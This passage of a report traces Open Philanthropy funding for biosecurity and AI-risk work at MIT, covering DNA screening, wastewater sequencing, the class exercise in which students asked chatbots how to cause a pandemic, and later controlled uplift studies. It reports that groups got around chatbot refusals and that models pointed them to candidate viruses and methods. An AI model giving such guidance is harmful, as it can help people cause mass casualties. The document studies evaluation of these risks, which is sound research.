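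The researchers count a refusal as a false alarm only if the gene has no real relation to a hazard. A scientist studying a less dangerous relative of a listed virus would therefore still have an order refused, but it would not count as a false alarm. Their solution is a digital permit that the laboratory's biosafety officer approves and the scientist attaches to the order. They expect fewer than 100 refused orders a day worldwide, so the burden would be small if the permits worked well. The trial on real orders was a poor measure of missed threats because nobody knew in advance which orders were dangerous, so the researchers ran separate tests with known hazards.

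Every hazard in the database was already public when the paper came out, so nobody had yet used SecureDNA to hide a new one. The system's immediate benefits were automation and customer privacy. It can't stop a supplier that refuses to use it, and Baum and colleagues expect AI protein-design tools to make this kind of screening less effective over time.

Open Philanthropy shared the cost with other donors. The Aphorism Foundation and Effective Giving, a donor adviser close to effective altruism, supported MIT and SecureBio. An anonymous philanthropist in mainland China supported Tsinghua University. The researchers took no government money, to keep the project neutral between countries. Among the researchers were Ronald Rivest of MIT and Adi Shamir of the Weizmann Institute, two of the three inventors of the RSA encryption method.

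### The 2024 test of DNA suppliers

Esvelt's group also tested how well the existing voluntary screening worked. With the FBI's approval, it placed orders with 38 suppliers for DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed over 50 million people. Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* that 36 of them had shipped it. He said everything the group and the companies did was legal, because no American law regulates DNA synthesis.

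Twelve of the companies willing to supply the DNA belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The consortium is a trade group whose members screen orders voluntarily and handle an estimated 80 percent of the world's DNA synthesis. It called the study misleading and said that its members had correctly screened both the orders and the customer, and that the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories. Esvelt told the senators that the person placing the orders had no ties to influenza research.

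Both may be right. If the companies trusted the customer because of MIT, the test doesn't show that they would have supplied a stranger, and the figure of 36 out of 38 exaggerates the danger. But a link to a famous university doesn't prove that someone has permission to work with a particular virus. Esvelt complained that companies had nobody to ask which researchers and projects were legitimate. He wanted an independent board to decide who should have access to dangerous DNA, and he pointed out that the consortium itself had asked Congress to regulate the industry.

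Esvelt also had a stake in the argument. He had helped found SecureDNA, which offers the kind of screening that a law might require, and MIT had filed a patent application naming him and a colleague. The service is free, so he would not profit from sales, but evidence that existing screening was weak would help SecureDNA attract donors and users.

The test came too late to prompt the main American rule. President Biden called for screening requirements in October 2023, and officials published a draft in April 2024, a month before the group released its results. The final version required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened, starting in April 2025. President Trump withdrew it in May 2025 and ordered a replacement by August, but Epstein and colleagues had seen none by June 2026. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would require every company selling synthetic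 DNA in the United States to screen.

The industry and its critics now largely agree that screening should be mandatory. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* asks legislators to require it, and *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* lists the chair of the consortium's board among the signatories. Some experts are less worried. Epstein and colleagues describe a view that screening rules are mostly symbolic because institutions already supervise the laboratories that use the DNA. Others have argued that buying DNA is only the first step in a complicated process, and that an attacker could get a pathogen in other ways.

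### Looking for new viruses in sewage

Besides screening, which is meant to stop an attacker from making a virus, Esvelt's group worked on detecting new viruses once they were spreading, whether man-made or natural. Most wastewater monitoring checks only for particular viruses and would miss any others. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which began as a project in Esvelt's lab, instead sequences all the genetic material it can recover from a sample. This produces a huge number of short sequences, called reads, most of which don't come from human viruses.

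A new virus would produce only a few of these reads at first. But when infections double, its reads should roughly double, while the reads from established microbes rise and fall around a steadier level. Analysts can therefore search for sequences whose read counts keep growing exponentially, including ones nobody has seen before.

How early they can find one depends on how many reads each infection produces. To measure this, the Nucleic Acid Observatory uses RA(1%), the share of all reads that would come from a virus if 1 percent of people had it, or had caught it that week. Multiplying this by the percentage of people infected, and by the total number of reads, gives the number to expect from the virus:

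virus reads = total reads × RA(1%) × percentage infected

Suppose RA(1%) is one in ten million and a laboratory sequences a billion reads each week. A new virus infects 0.01 percent of people at first and doubles every week, while an established virus stays at the same level.

| Week | People with the new virus | Reads from the new virus | Reads from the established virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1 | 20 |
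| 2 | 0.04% | 4 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | 0.64% | 64 | 20 |

In week 4 the established virus still produces more reads, but only the new virus's count is growing. If RA(1%) were ten times lower, the laboratory would need ten billion reads a week to see the same pattern at the same time. Without the extra reads, it would have to wait more than three weeks longer, until the outbreak had grown tenfold. Real counts would also vary by chance, which would make growth hard to recognise from the first few reads.

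The team originally estimated RA(1%) for 16 viruses by comparing sequencing data with public health figures. A later version of that research appeared in *The Lancet Microbe* in October 2025, according to SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe*. The estimates let planners work out how much sequencing they would need to detect an outbreak at a given stage, and what it would cost.

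The largest set of results comes from the Coalition for Agnostic Sequencing of Pathogens from Environmental Reservoirs, a network in which SecureBio works with other laboratories. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) covers 1,206 samples that the network collected at 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025. SecureBio (2026) reports that the network had produced 1.3 trillion reads and detected measles 21 times by March 2026. The first detection came from a single case in an area with over a million people. The fastest warning reached a local health partner seven days after the network collected the sample.

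Finding measles is easier than finding an unknown virus, because analysts can compare the reads with a measles genome. The 21 detections therefore show that the sequencing can pick up rare infections, but they do not test the search for exponential growth. SecureBio says it cannot judge the method's sensitivity to measles without knowing how many cases it missed. With a seven-day delay, an outbreak that doubles every week would be twice as large by the time anyone heard about it. SecureBio hopes to cut the delay to five days and, with a lot more money, to three.

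Other microbes in the wastewater make the search harder. In a study with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the company Ginkgo, SecureBio compared city sewage with waste from aircraft. Human viruses made up a much larger share of the sequencing reads in the aircraft samples, though SecureBio calls that result preliminary. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, explains that detection can depend less on whose waste a laboratory samples than on how much other microbes obscure the viruses. SecureBio also collects nasal swabs in Boston and had gathered over 16,000 by March 2026.

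SecureBio's software flags unusual reads for experts, who were struggling to keep up with the volume of data. AI models now handle the clear-cut cases, which has reduced the experts' work by about 80 percent.

### How the work left MIT

SecureDNA was largely outside MIT by the time its main paper appeared. Twelve of the paper's 30 authors listed the SecureDNA Foundation in Switzerland as an affiliation. Only Esvelt and Dana Gretton listed the Media Lab, and both also listed the foundation. A few others were elsewhere at MIT.

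The early-detection project, the Nucleic Acid Observatory, left more gradually. It began in Esvelt's lab and then became a joint project with SecureBio. The observatory's *NAO Updates January 2025* (2025) announced that the project had left MIT for SecureBio. It took the name SecureBio Detection in March 2026 and was due to move in April into a larger laboratory in Kendall Square, beside the MIT campus.

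Open Philanthropy's funding moved with the project. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* (2025) lists $3.43 million for the project in February 2025, a month after the announcement. The $2.65 million grant to MIT, mainly for early detection, still had almost a year left. MIT may have spent the money early, returned what was left or passed it on, but the funder doesn't say which in its description of the grant.

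SecureBio also received other awards from Open Philanthropy. *SecureBio Biosecurity Research* records $1,420,937 over three years, probably from November 2022. *SecureBio Pathogen Early Warning Project* records $570,000 for early-warning work under Jeff Kaufman, who now helps to run the detection project. *SecureBio — General Support* (2024) records the largest award, $4 million over three years, which SecureBio could spend on whatever it thought most useful, including its programme for testing AI models. In February 2026 SecureBio announced that the European Commission had chosen it to develop tests of the biological risks from AI.

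These four awards total $9.42 million, about 60 percent more than the funder gave the Media Lab for Esvelt's research. Counting only awards to MIT would therefore understate what the group started. But SecureBio's later results are not MIT research, even when former members of Esvelt's lab produced them.

A separate organisation is probably better suited than a university lab to running a monitoring network, which has to process samples every week for years. University labs rely heavily on students and postdocs, who leave after a few years and need to publish. Over the winter of 2025–26, SecureBio hired research scientists, an engineer and laboratory staff, some from biotechnology companies. It has also found money outside philanthropy, including a contract called ANTI-DOTE that, according to the Nucleic Acid Observatory, helped pay for wastewater sequencing. MIT went without the staff and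 equipment that its lab might otherwise have built up.

### The MIT group in 2026

Esvelt still leads Sculpting Evolution. MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt Granted Tenure* (2026) reports that he received tenure effective July 1, 2026. Tenure protects his job but not those of any staff paid from temporary funding such as grants and gifts.

The group's public description has changed back to emphasising ecosystems. AIChE's *Kevin Esvelt*, an undated profile from his time as an assistant professor, says that the laboratory broadly focuses on reducing catastrophic biological risks. MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt*, which lists him as an associate professor, a later rank, describes a group that studies and influences the evolution of ecosystems, and it does not emphasise pandemics. The group's best-known current project is Mice Against Ticks, which aims to engineer mice on the island of Nantucket to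 be immune to Lyme disease. If fewer mice carry the disease, fewer ticks should pick it up and pass it to people.

Esvelt still works on biosecurity. He co-wrote an article in *Science* about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. He also studies the dangerous biological information that AI chatbots can give their users. But SecureBio and the SecureDNA Foundation now do most of the engineering that Open Philanthropy paid his group to start.

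The group's largest grant from Open Philanthropy ended around December 2025, and the funder does not appear to have announced another. Any money left from the $264,000 gift could still be supporting research, because the funder gave no public end date.

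## The MIT course that tested chatbots on pandemic risk

In June 2023 Kevin Esvelt, the journalist Michael Specter and three co-authors reported on an exercise in which an MIT class asked chatbots to help it cause a pandemic. It lasted an hour and had no control group. Policy papers soon cited it as evidence that AI could make biological weapons accessible to untrained people. A critic then accused Open Philanthropy of funding both the evidence and the organisations that cited it.

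### Open Philanthropy's grants for the course

Specter, a staff writer at The New Yorker, teaches the class with Esvelt. Open Philanthropy's *Michael Specter — Course Development Support* records $85,000 in November 2021 for his part in the class and for a seminar for MIT's Knight Science Journalism fellows. Open Philanthropy's *Michael Specter — Existential Risk Courses at MIT* records $110,000 in September 2022 for the same two courses. Good Ventures' *Michael Specter — Existential Risk Courses at MIT (2023)* records $60,000 for them a year later. The awards total $255,000, but the funder lists only the first under MIT's name.

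Open Philanthropy took the first step by inviting applications for courses on topics relevant to its grantmaking, whereas Esvelt was already interested in biosecurity before it funded his lab. There is no sign that it chose the syllabus or asked for the chatbot exercise, which took place between the second and third awards. The $110,000 probably paid for some of Specter's teaching that term.

MIT's *Safeguarding the Future* (2024), the course syllabus for the following spring, has sessions on nuclear weapons, surveillance, energy and climate, mental illness and the moral status of animals, as well as AI and pandemics. Jason Crawford of Roots of Progress, an organisation that promotes technological progress, spoke as a guest and argued that people have been gaining control over their future rather than losing it. The reading list included an essay on techno-optimism by Vitalik Buterin and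 an article by Émile Torres, a prominent critic of effective altruism.

The AI session was closer to the funder's views. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy led it, and the required reading included a plan by Holden Karnofsky, one of the funder's founders, for reducing AI risk. The other readings mostly took the danger seriously and disagreed about how, or how quickly, it might arise. The reading list included little argument that people exaggerate the danger.

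Esvelt and Specter also prepared students for public debate. The students wrote several short pieces, and Specter taught a session on explaining technical subjects to people without scientific training. MIT's *Safeguarding the Future* (2025) includes op-eds among the assignments and several classes for projects. Cotra was due to return as a guest that year. Open Philanthropy seems to have made no further award to Specter after September 2023, but the course could apparently continue without one.

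### One hour with the chatbots

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the exercise. People can use dual-use biotechnology for good or for harm. Students and instructors formed three groups of three or four, and no one with graduate-level training in the sciences took part. The participants had no technical background in the life sciences but had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics in class.

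Each group shared one computer with access to several chatbots, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing and Bard. The groups spent an hour asking how someone might choose, design and obtain an agent likely to cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four viruses and pointed the groups to published scientific methods. Two groups got around occasional refusals, and the third met none. The chatbots also made mistakes. For one of the viruses, they left out an essential requirement, an omission that a novice could hardly have noticed.

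Soice and colleagues concluded that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified". But they wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause one if released. They called their work a classroom exercise, "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments", and based their account on what each group reported at the end of the hour.

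The exercise's main weakness is that no group tried the same task without a chatbot. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so it is unclear how much of what they found came from the chatbots. The exercise therefore could not show that chatbots were more useful than a search engine, though it could have shown that they were useless if they had refused every question or answered with nonsense.

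Soice and colleagues recommended that outside experts test new models before release, that developers remove the most dangerous publications from training data, and that companies screen all synthetic DNA. At the top of the paper, Esvelt listed an affiliation with the SecureDNA Foundation, which offers such screening, and both he and Emily Soice listed SecureBio. The acknowledgements include members of the class but no funder, so a reader would not learn that Open Philanthropy was supporting both Specter's teaching and SecureBio.

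### How policy papers used the exercise

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, cited the exercise to support a claim that chatbots could give step-by-step instructions for making deadly pathogens. The claim went further than the exercise, because the students ran out of time before they could ask a chatbot to take them through a laboratory procedure. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, cited the exercise twice in a policy paper on whether developers should release powerful models openly. Helena, a think tank, cited it in a statement after a meeting on AI and biosecurity.

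Sandbrink (2023) was more careful in citing the exercise. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* describes it as an example of how chatbots might help someone plan an attack, but notes that no comparison group looked for the same information on the internet. Open Philanthropy funded Sandbrink's doctorate.

In the 2025 syllabus, Esvelt and Specter tell students that class exercises can turn into manuscripts, attract coverage in *Science* and help bring about "the Executive Order on AI", which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order included DNA screening, one of the paper's recommendations. But biosecurity experts had argued for screening since 2006, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also warned Congress about AI and biological attacks in 2023. The exercise may have helped bring about the order, but the syllabus offers no evidence that it did.

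Dance called the course a "stunning demonstration" in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, a later New York Times article about Esvelt.

### The dispute over a shared funder

In autumn 2023 a writer using the name 1a3orn checked every source on biological risk in the Centre for the Governance of AI's paper. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), 1a3orn proposed two tests for the claim that openly released models make bioterrorism more likely. A model would have to provide information that an attacker could not easily get elsewhere, and lack of information would have to be a major obstacle to an attack. If the hardest part is working in a laboratory or getting the materials, a better explanation of the biology won't help much.

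The classroom exercise failed the first test because it did not compare chatbots with the internet. A 2023 follow-up study by SecureBio, in which people with some knowledge of biology questioned an openly released model, had the same fault. 1a3orn complained that a surprising number of citations led back to one bad experiment, and that Open Philanthropy had funded most of the people and organisations involved.

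| Recipient | Connection with the exercise | Open Philanthropy money, according to 1a3orn |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Two of the authors worked there | About $1.4 million |
| Helena | Cited it in a statement | $500,000 |
| Jonas Sandbrink | Cited it in an article | $77,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Cited it in an overview of AI risks | At least $4 million |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Cited it in a policy paper | At least $5 million |

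These sums total about $11 million, but most of the money went to organisations that work on many other subjects. The list leaves out the most direct link, the awards to Specter for teaching the course that included the exercise.

1a3orn suggested that Open Philanthropy might have wanted to know whether open models were dangerous and, through an oversight, funded studies that could not show this, or that it might have wanted "science" for policy papers to cite in support of a ban it already favoured. 1a3orn acknowledged that the truth could lie in between, but accused the funder of paying for research "always going to give the same result".

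One commenter on *Propaganda or Science* had worked for 18 months at a research organisation with Open Philanthropy funding, and could remember only one project that the funder had suggested. Others pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded sceptics. 1a3orn had approvingly cited a researcher's view that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, and Open Philanthropy had supported the institute that employed that researcher. It also funded work arguing that AI contributes little to biological risk.

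Some commenters thought 1a3orn had misdescribed the policy paper. It recommended that developers assess each model and be willing to keep a dangerous one closed, and it stated in a footnote that it was not claiming existing models were already too risky. 1a3orn replied that the paper described the danger in terms of distant future models but called for action soon.

A SecureBio employee, who disclosed the Open Philanthropy funding, said that people who work on biological risk often have evidence they think would be dangerous to publish. The employee admitted that this makes mistakes hard to correct, because someone who has misunderstood a secret example will not hear from the people who could explain the error. 1a3orn replied that anyone who wants new laws based on secret information needs to be especially careful with the evidence they do publish, and suggested that they pay critics to work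 with them.

The criticism of the methods was right, and the other side largely accepted it. A researcher who co-wrote SecureBio's follow-up study agreed that a group using only search engines would have made the study more rigorous, and said the team had considered including one but decided against it.

The accusation about Open Philanthropy's motives is much weaker, because nobody produced evidence that it had asked for a particular result. But the funder could influence the research without asking, since it mostly chose people who already worried about engineered pandemics, and they then read and cited each other's work. A shared belief that the danger was real could explain why so few of them asked for a control group.

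### The first controlled studies

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the next studies, which included the missing comparison. The research organisation RAND randomly assigned 45 people, working in teams, to plan an attack with the internet alone or with a chatbot as well. Experts did not score the plans made with a chatbot significantly higher. An OpenAI study of 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates, also found no statistically significant gain. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not publish enough detail for outsiders to judge it.

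Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time did not pose an immediate risk. They also stressed that getting information is only an early step, and that an attacker must still make the pathogen and spread it. This was the main sceptical review, and one of its co-authors, the MIT student Stephen Casper, had a fellowship from FLI, a donor close to effective altruism.

The sceptical evidence had weaknesses too. A study may find no significant difference only because it was too small to detect one. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in all three studies that compared chatbots with the internet. Three of the review's authors worked at the AI company Cohere or its research arm, and a fourth at Mistral, another AI company. Their employers stood to gain if regulators worried less about biological risk.

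The two sides use the same number differently. The MIT syllabus warns that about 30,000 people could make a pandemic virus on their own, while Peppin and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000, partly from Esvelt's work, to show how few people have the necessary skills and materials.

### SecureBio's virology test

In 2025 SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to solve practical problems in virology experiments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AI model did better than 94 percent of expert virologists, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities.

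The experts averaged about 22 percent, largely because of the scoring. Each question gives several statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every true one. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each correctly 75 percent of the time. If the judgements are independent, the expert gets the whole question right about 24 percent of the time (0.75⁵). A low score therefore doesn't mean the experts knew little, and a small improvement on each statement can raise the final mark a lot.

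The experts could use any resource except AI or their colleagues, but working virologists do ask colleagues for help. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a $37,000 grant from March 2025 to measure how well experts do on the test as a group. This would be a fairer comparison, and it could make the AI models look less impressive. In the same month, Open Philanthropy recommended $18,550 for a public dashboard of models' biology scores, according to Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard*. The funder 1a3orn had criticised was therefore still paying for evidence on the same question, but also for better ways to check it.

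### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Two studies from February 2026 came much closer to testing what the MIT class had claimed. Both compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, and both mostly used models from mid-2025.

Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio and the company Scale AI, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, each worked either with AI or without it, usually on a single longer task.

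In a study by Zhang and colleagues, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or about three and a half times. The study reports that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the AI models often did better alone than when novices used them.

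The second study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned half of them to use AI. Over eight weeks, participants came in for up to 39 four-hour sessions and tried, without instruction, to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus, and the AI models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

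| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's virology test (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| SecureBio's human pathogen test (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Long virology design problem (Zhang and colleagues) | 58.2% | 53.4% |
| Growing cells in the laboratory (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Three main laboratory tasks together (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

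The first three rows show average scores, and the last two show the share of people who succeeded. AI helped a lot on most written questions, but in the laboratory, four people with AI completed the main tasks, compared with five without it. The models were of the same generation, so the difference between the written and laboratory results probably comes from the work itself. Participants in the laboratory had to handle cells without contaminating them and judge by eye whether the cells were healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

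The long virology problem is the most relevant to the 2023 dispute. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper, and those with AI no longer had an advantage. They suspect this was because participants had to interpret a single paper instead of finding the right literature. If so, the result supports 1a3orn's first test, because a person who already has a good source gains less from a chatbot. But across the whole study, they suggest that AI may have helped more by correcting major errors than by gathering information. The virology result is also uncertain because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions.

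Hong and colleagues' trial leaves open the possibility that AI is useful in a laboratory. They had expected about 19 percent of people without AI to finish the main tasks, and about 40 percent of those with it. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

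AI from mid-2025 seems to have given untrained people modest help in the laboratory and probably did not more than triple their chances of success. Models have improved since then, and people are getting better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their study left out some obstacles an attacker would face, such as buying materials and setting up a laboratory.

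Government scientists investigated the same question in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). They ran a small pilot with Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had never done laboratory biology, comparing an AI reasoning model with the internet alone on a standard exercise with bacteria. They started from the view that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person, which is close to 1a3orn's second test.

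### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the 2023 paper's proposal to remove dangerous publications from training data by training several small language models from scratch. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded all flagged documents, about 8 percent of the main training data. In another version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones.

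The filtered models had much less knowledge of dangerous biology than an unfiltered model but did as well on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. This resistance matters most for openly released models, because anyone can retrain them and the developer cannot take them back.

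Soice and colleagues had estimated that removing under 1 percent of the publications in PubMed, a large database of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all the risk. The two percentages refer to different collections, but the keyword filter clearly removed a lot of harmless text along with the dangerous material. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. Bing, one of the chatbots in the MIT class, could search the web, so filtering would have been only a partial solution.

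### Company assessments and new funders

By 2025 the largest AI companies were treating biological misuse as a practical problem. O'Brien and colleagues quote three of their assessments. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent, and Google DeepMind expected that a model might reach the company's warning level within months. The companies were being careful under uncertainty, and none of them had established that a model made an attack feasible.

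Scores on the written tests have kept rising. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the AI model Beam answered 61 percent of the questions correctly on SecureBio's human pathogen test. The experts' median was below 31 percent, and the models that Zhang and colleagues tested had averaged 41 percent. SecureBio supplied both the questions and the expert comparison, so an organisation that grew from Esvelt's MIT group now helps to define what counts as a dangerous level of knowledge. Beam's developer left out 172 of the 279 questions on the virology test because they included images, and neither test measures what a person can do in a laboratory.

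The risk may also be shifting from chatbots to AI agents. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, expects agents to run specialised biology software for their users and explain the results in plain language, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Neither the MIT exercise nor the 2026 laboratory trial tested agents running such software. Belfer Center researchers at Harvard still count laboratories, trained staff and specialised equipment among the barriers to misuse, and describe DNA screening as a major gap. The case for screening is strong even if chatbots help very little, because trained people can order DNA too.

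More organisations now pay for this research. The funders of Hong and colleagues' trial included Sentinel Bio, which supports biosecurity work, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The researchers consulted funders about parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. OpenAI has also committed $1 million to a set of grants whose recipients include the Nuclear Threat Initiative, according to Scientific American.

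AI companies have a more obvious financial interest in the answer than Open Philanthropy had in 2023. Hong and colleagues took two steps to guard against bias that the MIT class did not. They registered their main measure of success before the trial began, and they kept the people who assessed the samples from knowing which participants had used AI.

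## What the money built

Open Philanthropy recommended about $29.2 million for catastrophic-risk work at MIT between March 2019 and January 2025. FutureTech accounted for 70 percent of that, Kevin Esvelt's group for 22 percent and Aleksander Madry's lab for 5 percent. The student group, the courses and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group shared the rest.

### Adding up the awards

| Group | Year of award | Form and route | Amount |
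|---|---|---|---|
| FutureTech | 2020, 2022, 2023 | Grants to MIT | $16,739,360 |
| FutureTech | 2025 | Gift to MIT | $3,600,000 |
| Esvelt's group | 2019, 2021, 2022, and probably by early 2024 | Grants to the MIT Media Lab | $5,538,881 |
| Esvelt's group | After December 2022 | Gift to the MIT Media Lab | $264,000 |
| Esvelt's group | 2021, 2022 | Grants to BERI | $551,571 |
| Madry's lab | 2021 | Grant to MIT | $1,430,000 |
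| MIT AI Alignment | 2023, and one undated | Grants to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | $756,221 |
| Michael Specter's courses | 2021 | Grant to MIT | $85,000 |
| Michael Specter's courses | 2022, 2023 | Grants to Specter | $170,000 |
| Hadfield-Menell's group | 2024 | Grant to BERI | $30,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$29,165,033** |

A quarter of this money does not appear under MIT's name in Open Philanthropy's old database, mostly because the funder listed the Media Lab separately. The table excludes the $3.1 million that the database lists for pneumonia diagnostics.

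Two entries may be too high. The table includes the whole $890,000 DNA-screening grant under Esvelt's group, although Aarhus University may have received $474,000 of it. Open Philanthropy also lists a $100,000 grant to BERI separately from four others worth $451,571, and may have counted it twice. Correcting for both would lower the total to $28.6 million and Esvelt's group's share to 20 percent.

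Other omissions make the total too low. Adding the four Open Phil AI Fellowships at MIT and Hadfield-Menell's share of the April 2022 alignment round, assuming it was split equally, would bring the total to nearly $31 million. That figure still leaves out an earlier BERI award of unknown size for Hadfield-Menell's group. The table also excludes the $9.4 million for SecureBio, which is a separate organisation, and money from other donors such as FLI and Jaan Tallinn.

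More than half of the $29.2 million dates from 2022, the year of FutureTech's $13.3 million grant. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have announced any more awards to these groups since changing its name.

MIT has probably added several million dollars of its own to cover overhead. If the funder's 10 percent cap on overhead applied to every grant to the university, and MIT would otherwise have charged its full rate on all the spending, it had to cover about $9 million at its 2020 rate or $11 million at its 2026 rate. The real figure is lower because some spending, such as tuition, carries no overhead.

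### Small for MIT, large for one lab

The last grant with a known end date runs until about July 2027. Over the roughly eight years from the first award to that date, the $29.2 million averages about $3.5 million a year. MIT reports spending $891.9 million on campus research in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, so the yearly average is about 0.4 percent of that. The $29.2 million total is about one thousandth of MIT's endowment, which was $29.2 billion in June 2026, according to MIT News' *MIT releases financials and endowment figures for 2026* (2026).

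In fiscal 2025, the grants probably supplied more than the average. Four of the larger ones were running, and if their holders spent them at an even rate, they came to about $5.2 million that year. That is 0.6 percent of campus research, or nearly 5 percent of the $109.7 million that came from foundations and other nonprofits. FutureTech also received a $3.6 million gift that year, which would be additional because MIT records gifts separately. The gift was about 1 percent of the $360.9 million in foundation gifts that MIT's *Operating Financials* lists for the year.

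Foundations and nonprofits paid for $90 million of campus research in fiscal 2020, according to MIT's *Research Expenditures*. By fiscal 2025 their spending had grown by almost $20 million, and Open Philanthropy may account for nearly a quarter of the increase. But its grants couldn't do much to protect the university from federal cuts. Federal agencies paid for about $571 million of campus research in fiscal 2025. The Tech's *Clarity and additional context on MIT’s financials* (2026) put the later fall in federally funded research at 16 percent. If that applied to the whole $571 million, the loss would be around $90 million a year, three times what Open Philanthropy gave these groups in six years.

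The same money is a very large sum for a single lab. MIT had about 5,730 researchers on campus in fall 2025, and its research spending averages roughly $156,000 per researcher. At that rate, FutureTech's two overlapping grants, worth about $4 million a year, would pay for 26 people. The average is rough because campus spending also covers students and equipment, but few professors can expect one donor to support a group of that size for several years.

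MIT's own grants for similar subjects are much smaller. Diehl (2026), in *SERC awards third round of seed grants to MIT researchers*, reports that the university's programme on the social and ethical responsibilities of computing chose eight projects from over 70 proposals. Their topics ranged from equity in music to AI governance. Each project could receive up to $92,000, so the eight would receive at most $736,000, less than a fifth of what FutureTech was getting from Open Philanthropy in a year.

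MIT has become a very minor recipient of Coefficient Giving's funding. The funder's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published after August 2026, gives the yearly totals below.

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and building the field | Biosecurity | New awards to the MIT groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | $30,000, plus one of unknown size |
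| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | $3.6 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far | None announced |

The last column covers only awards with a known date, so it may leave out a small grant or gift. The funder may also count FutureTech's research on AI trends under AI policy rather than the first category. The first category combines several teams' grants, and the technical safety team alone gave over $150 million in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for a fellowship with that team. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $352 million across the first category, twelve times the total for MIT since 2019.

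Esvelt's group once mattered more to the funder's biosecurity work than any MIT group now does to its AI work. In 2024 the group's two active grants came to about $1.2 million a year, or 4 percent of the funder's biosecurity giving that year, although the other institutions on the screening project received part of the money.

### Staff, trained people, tools and organisations

| | Still at MIT | Moved away or grew elsewhere |
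|---|---|---|
| Staff | FutureTech's researchers | The early-detection team, now at SecureBio |
| Trained people | Current doctoral students and members of MIT AI Alignment | Former students at AI companies, nonprofits, government bodies and other universities |
| Tools and datasets | The AI Risk Repository | SecureDNA's screening system, SecureBio's virology test and wastewater data |
| Organisations | FutureTech and MIT AI Alignment | SecureBio and the SecureDNA Foundation |

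FutureTech is the only group that used the money to build a large staff and keep it at MIT. Esvelt hired specialists too, but most of the engineering moved to SecureBio and the SecureDNA Foundation.

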